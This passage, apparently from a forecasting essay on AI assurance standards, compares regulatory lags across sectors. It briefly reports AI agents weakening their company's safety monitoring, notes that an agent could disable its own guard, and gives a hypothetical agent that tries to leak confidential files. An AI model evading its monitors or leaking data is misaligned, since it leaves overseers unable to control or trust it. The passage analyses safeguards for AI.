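First guidance clearly exists. The earliest candidate is the NIST framework, which covers AI in general. If the guidance must be specific to advanced general-purpose models, the code of conduct that the G7 countries published in October 2023 could be used instead. The guidance lag is one calendar year in either case.

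| Clock starts at | Years to first guidance (2023) | Wait for a full standard by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | 1 | 4 years so far |
| Agents (2025) | guidance came 2 years earlier | 1 year so far |

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't count as a full standard because it doesn't grade AI systems by the harm they could do or set performance requirements. A regulator has accepted EN 18286, but the standard covers only quality management and mainly concerns high-risk systems, not the models inside them.

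The EU code comes closest to a full standard. The Commission accepts it, most of the large Western developers have signed it, and it places more requirements on the most capable models than on others. But for those models, each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, so two signatories could test similar models, get similar results and reach opposite decisions about release. The first DO-178 was similarly vague. Counting the code as a full standard would put the lag from first use at three years.

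## What the historical lags imply for AI assurance

In the four earlier sectors, a full standard arrived between 14 and 34 years after first use. The same lag from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would put a full standard for general-purpose AI between 2036 and 2056. This forecast depends on the comparison with those sectors, and AI differs from them in ways that could shorten or lengthen the wait.

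### How reference-class forecasting works

Reference-class forecasting estimates how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, instead of adding up the time each step should take, as people usually do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s. Kahneman later illustrated it with a team he had belonged to, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to need about two years but took eight. After the team made that estimate, one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

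The forecaster first assumes that the new case is a typical member of the class, then adjusts for a difference only if there is good evidence that it matters. With just four past cases, the simplest assumption is that AI is exchangeable with them. This means that nothing known beforehand gives a reason to expect any one of the five to be faster or slower than the others. Each of the five then has the same chance of having the shortest lag, and the same chance of having the longest:

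- before 2036: one in five;
- from 2036 to 2056: three in five;
- after 2056: one in five.

With n past cases, the chance of a lag shorter than all of them is 1/(n + 1).

The forecast is probably less certain than these figures suggest. The car and medical standards both draw on IEC 61508. If industry, medical devices and cars count as one case, the class has two members instead of four, and each one-in-five chance becomes one in three. All four sectors also eventually got a standard, so the class includes no failures like the 40% of teams that never finished. One in five is therefore probably too low for "after 2056 or never".

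### Three starting dates

The forecast also depends on when the clock starts.

| Clock starts at | Years to a full standard in the four sectors | Forecast for AI | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use (2022) | 14–34 | 2036–2056 | 2053 |
| First safety role (2025) | 12–26 | 2037–2051 | 2046–47 |
| First guidance (2023) | 10–17 | 2033–2040 | 2037 |

The guidance clock has the narrowest range, but it relies on AI's first guidance being as useful as the first guidance in earlier sectors. The NIST framework of January 2023 lists topics for a company to consider and is much less specific than the checklists HSE published for industrial software in 1987. If the EU code of July 2025 is the fairer equivalent, the forecast moves to 2035–2042.

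### Is AI a typical case?

AI's guidance lag was one year, while the four sectors took 4, 16, 17 and 18. That looks like good evidence that AI is different, but an exchangeable fifth case would still have had a one-in-five chance of coming first. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that AI is either like the others or a faster kind of case that was certain to come first. After seeing the result, the probability of the faster kind is:

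(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

This is moderate evidence that AI is quick to get guidance, but weaker evidence that it will be quick to get a standard, because most of the work of agreeing on checkable requirements comes after the guidance. Older uses of machine learning also suggest that a standard will be slow to arrive. By December 2026, cars with learned components had gone 11 years without a full standard, and medical devices with learned components had gone 31.

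### The 2013 estimates, brought up to date

A larger reference class would help. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* estimated the lag at more than 5 years for high-frequency trading, more than 6 for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking. These lags end with legislation, and two of the three had not ended by 2013.

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, became possible in about 1998 and was marginal until 2005. On 6 May 2010 American share prices briefly collapsed in the "flash crash". Five weeks later the US Securities and Exchange Commission published rules for a pilot scheme covering some shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The EU's fuller rules, which require firms to test their trading algorithms and be able to shut them off, applied from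 January 2018, about 20 years after the technology became possible.

The 2013 notes measure the lag for self-driving cars from 2005, when several driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by an American defence agency. Nevada passed the first law on them in 2011, but the early state laws left difficult liability questions unresolved. The EU adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022, 17 years after the race.

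Telephone hacking began in the mid-1960s, when people discovered how to make free calls by playing tones into the line. The United States passed its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about 20 years later, in 1986. The estimate of 30 years seems to include the time it took for prosecutions to become common. That law punishes intruders but doesn't require makers to show that their products are secure. The EU passed a broad law requiring this, the Cyber Resilience Act, only in 2024, nearly 60 years after telephone hacking began.

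Adding these cases to the original four gives lags of 14, 17, 20, 20, 31, 31 and 34 years if hacking counts as 20. The median is then 20 years, which gives a forecast of 2042. If hacking counts as 30, the median is 30 years and the forecast moves to 2052. One debatable date shifts the forecast by a decade, so the larger set of cases is not much more reliable than the original four.

### Other attempts to measure the lag

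Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, proposes an index that starts when someone first documents a way in which a technology fails. It adds the time from there to a voluntary framework, from the framework to a law, and from the law to enforcement:

(framework − documentation) + (law − framework) + (enforcement − law).

The middle dates cancel out, so the index is the time from documentation to enforcement. Wedd's AI example is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text make a model disobey its user. Researchers documented it in September 2022, and by March 2026, over 40 months later, no government was enforcing a law that specifically required protection against it. For aviation, Wedd gives about 4.5 months, from the first Boeing 737 MAX crash to the grounding of the aircraft.

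Comparing protection against prompt injection with the grounding of the 737 MAX is unfair to AI. Regulators grounded the plane with powers they already had, whereas protection against prompt injection would need new technical requirements. The ten years from DO-178 to DO-178B would be a better aviation comparison. Wedd also sells services related to the research.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 U.S. federal documents on AI and found that some measures took up to 664 days from proposal to enactment, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. But the 664-day figure is weak evidence about how quickly Congress could act on AI safety, because it comes from a section of a flood-forecasting law that mentioned AI as a research topic.

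Workplace safety rules are a closer match because they contain technical requirements that an inspector can check. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US workplace safety agency's seven-stage rulemaking process can take 10 to 12 years. At that pace, an agency that began writing an AI rule in 2027 would finish between 2037 and 2039, close to the median from the guidance clock.

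*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, proposes that authorities track shorter delays. One is reporting latency, the time it takes the people responsible for responding to learn of an incident. This was about three months for the OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. Tracking such delays could show within a year or two whether oversight is getting faster, long before anyone knows the final lag.

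Products also take time to reach users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. Few patients are exposed during that time, so measuring the lag in safety standards from the first successful research would exaggerate the danger. Experts disagree about whether such delays will shrink.

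### Reasons to expect a shorter wait

The committees working on AI have precedents to follow. Hung and colleagues found that risks tend to get more attention when they resemble ones regulators already handle. Of their 684 documents, 332 mentioned the security of AI systems and 73 of those set out detailed measures. Only nine mentioned the risks of many AI agents interacting, and one of those gave details.

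In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) borrow directly from aviation. They argue that no major AI framework gives a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a way to verify that a system meets it, and they propose a two-stage fix. An authority first sets a maximum failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. Statistical tools then randomly disturb the system's inputs and estimate an upper bound on its failure rate, without access to its inner workings. The estimates came within 1% of the exact answer on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for that answer to be calculated.

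This approach suits a chatbot less well than the automatic braking system on which Levy and Perl demonstrate it. The tools cover random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, and they assume that the model's scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment. Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would require that assumption to hold far beyond anything observed in the tests. Levy and Perl also cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Having precedents to copy does not guarantee speed either, since the car industry had the most to copy and took the longest.

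Regulators are also paying attention much earlier than they did with older software. Italy used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT temporarily four months after its launch, and China's rules for generative AI took effect within nine months. The EU's duties for high-risk AI are on hold until technical standards are ready, much as aviation rules were before DO-178. Avionics was the fastest of the four sectors to get an assurance standard.

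AI may also make some of the evidence easier to produce. A formal proof covers every input a program may receive, which ordinary testing cannot do, but such proofs used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Language models' tendency to make things up matters less here than elsewhere because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so the model has to try again.

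EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the proofs. The proofs cover 239 points at which test programs enter the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of chip and operating system. They show that the programs won't crash under those conditions, but not that a library does what its users want.

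Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the specification has become the bottleneck because proofs have become easier to produce. A requirement such as "this chatbot must not give dangerous medical advice" is much harder to specify than "this program must not crash". The proofs also concern ordinary code, whereas a chatbot's behaviour comes mostly from its learned weights.

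Aviation's serious software failures came from bad requirements, so making proofs easier to produce mainly speeds up work that the industry already did well. Easier proofs could shorten the wait for a standard covering the ordinary software in an AI product, but the hardest part of the standard would still need a different method.

### What carries over from critical systems

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains in more detail where older methods stop working. It divides the assurance of a system such as an autopilot into eight steps. The last column of the table below applies this analysis to a general-purpose model.

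| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail | The developer doesn't know where customers will use the model |
| 2. State what the system must do | Keep the aircraft within a set range of altitude | Almost anything a user asks |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | They differ for each use |
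| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Few agreed limits exist |
| 5. Check that these cover every hazard | Engineers repeat steps 3 to 5 until nothing new turns up | The list of hazards has no natural end |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Engineers write the control rules | Training produces the rules, and nobody can read them fully |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests from the outside |
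| 8. Argue that all this is enough | An assurance case | Possible, but the evidence is weak |

Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any learned system, even one with a fixed use, such as a pedestrian detector. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so steps 1 to 5 are difficult too. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies that build applications must carry out those five steps, and that model developers should work out which general claims about a model would help those companies most. They also suggest fully assuring a few representative applications. This is probably the most practical route to a standard, since a committee could write requirements for a hospital's chatbot years before it could write them for every use of the underlying model.

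Several older techniques still work when nobody fully understands a component. One is to guard it with a simpler program. Suppose a company's AI agent handles email, and in one task in 100 it tries to send a confidential file to an outsider. A guard that misses one such attempt in 10,000 would reduce the leaks to one per million tasks:

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The guard can be ordinary code, so engineers could prove it correct with the help of AI. But the calculation assumes that the agent and the guard fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn against taking that for granted. Unlike an autopilot, an AI agent with enough access could also disable its own guard, much as OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. The guard therefore has to run where the agent cannot change it.

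Assurance cases also carry over to AI, if companies write them sceptically. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that reviewers attach specific doubts to the argument, such as "the tests contained no encrypted files". The company must then answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Software can update parts of the case automatically when the product changes, which would help with models that change every few months.

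AI assurance lacks a theory that connects what testers measure to what users need to know. In aviation, a company can measure whether its tests exercised every condition in the code. If they did, an accepted theory lets it conclude that the program contains no unreachable code. A company that has attacked its chatbot 10,000 times without success has no comparable theory for drawing conclusions about the next million users from that result. Bloomfield and Rushby think that such tests give very low confidence, and that critical systems need different methods rather than more of the same.

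### Reasons to expect a longer wait

The lack of such a theory is the best reason to expect a long wait. The earlier committees couldn't measure software reliability either, but they could agree on good practice because programmers could read the code and explain why it failed. Nobody can yet reliably inspect a large model and explain why it failed.

A full standard also has to address acceptable risk, and people may hold AI to a stricter limit than they hold each other. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. At the American rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, that would allow one death in roughly 8 billion miles. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 38 billion miles without a death. Chatbots have no obvious unit of use, comparable to miles driven, in which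 to express such a limit.

Narayanan and colleagues give two more reasons AI standards have been slow. People don't agree on what counts as AI, which makes it hard to agree on measurements. The technology also changes quickly and has many applications, so a standard written for one design may be useful only briefly and for few systems.

Competition could lengthen the wait too. A developer that spends six months gathering safety evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't, and countries similarly worry about falling behind each other. For example, stock exchanges and British members of the European Parliament held at least 49 meetings about the proposed EU rules on high-frequency trading, according to a count quoted in the 2013 notes. The British government opposed several of the measures, and London's financial firms had a lot of business to lose.

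Competition can also lead companies to support standards. American boiler makers and early airlines both wanted national rules for commercial reasons. AI companies could want the same if states and countries keep passing different laws. The effect of competition probably depends on whether a standard also binds a company's main rivals.

### The lag in product generations

The 14-year lag in avionics was short for aircraft makers but would be long for an AI company. Boeing's 767 entered service in 1982, its 777 in 1995 and its 787 in 2011, so the generations came 13 and 16 years apart and the lag lasted about one generation. Carmakers typically redesign a model every five to seven years, so their 34-year lag lasted about five to seven generations.

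ChatGPT launched with a GPT-3.5 model. In the four years to December 2026, OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6, or one new generation about every 16 months. Smaller updates can come much faster. GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 in under 100 days.

| Standard lag | Aircraft generations | AI generations at 16 months each | AI updates at 100 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years (avionics) | about 1 | about 10 | about 50 |
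| 31 years (industry, medical devices) | about 2 | about 23 | about 110 |
| 34 years (cars) | 2–3 | about 25 | about 125 |

If lags depended on generations instead of years, AI should already have its standard or should get it soon. A lag of one generation, as in avionics, would have ended in early 2024, and a lag of five to seven, as in cars, would end between 2029 and 2032. The lag probably depends on both generations and years. Engineers learn from each new generation, so faster releases produce experience sooner, but meetings, public consultations and national votes take as long as they ever did. The IEC and ISO software standards took a median of six years to draft, which is four or five AI generations.

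A standard can stay useful even when the technology it covers changes quickly. DO-178B lasted through almost two decades of rapid growth in aircraft software because it left the choice of design to companies. An AI standard could also last if it specified what evidence a company must produce for each new model. A standard that named particular tests would become outdated much faster, partly because developers can train their models to pass them.

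### What would change the estimate

The three starting dates give medians of 2037, 2046–47 and 2053. The last deserves the least weight because its lags include years in which nobody's safety depended on the software. The early 2040s, halfway between the other two, is a reasonable central estimate for a full standard for general-purpose AI. The standard has perhaps a one-in-five chance of coming before 2033, and at least the same chance of coming after 2056 or never.

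Some future events should change that central estimate. The sizes of the changes below are judgements, based on historical comparisons where they exist.

| Observation | Change to the central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission requests standards for general-purpose models | About 5 years earlier | The first AI Act standard took 41 months from request to citation, but it covers only quality management |
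| A major government requires approval before a model's release | About 5 years earlier | Avionics waited 11 years less than the median of the other three sectors after its first safety role, and approval explains perhaps half of that |
| Aviation agrees on how to assure learned components at levels A and B | About 3 years earlier | This would supply a method for strict requirements, though only for models with a narrow task |
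| The EU's risk management standard is still missing in December 2027 | About 2 years later | Even a formal request and a legal deadline would have failed to produce it on time |
| An AI system causes a serious accident | Little or none | The Therac-25 overdoses made no visible difference to the wait for medical software guidance |
| No full standard exists at the end of 2040 | To about 2048 | AI would have outlasted all four sectors on the guidance clock, and the three remaining dates on the safety-role clock are 2045, 2048 and 2051 |

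The changes overlap, because a government that required approval before release would probably also request standards. Seeing both should therefore move the estimate by less than ten years.

An accident could still have a large effect on the law. Regulators introduced trading pauses five weeks after the flash crash, and a government could restrict a dangerous use of AI just as quickly. But the fuller European rules on trading algorithms came more than seven years after the crash. A quick restriction on AI would also leave companies without an agreed way to show that their models are safe.
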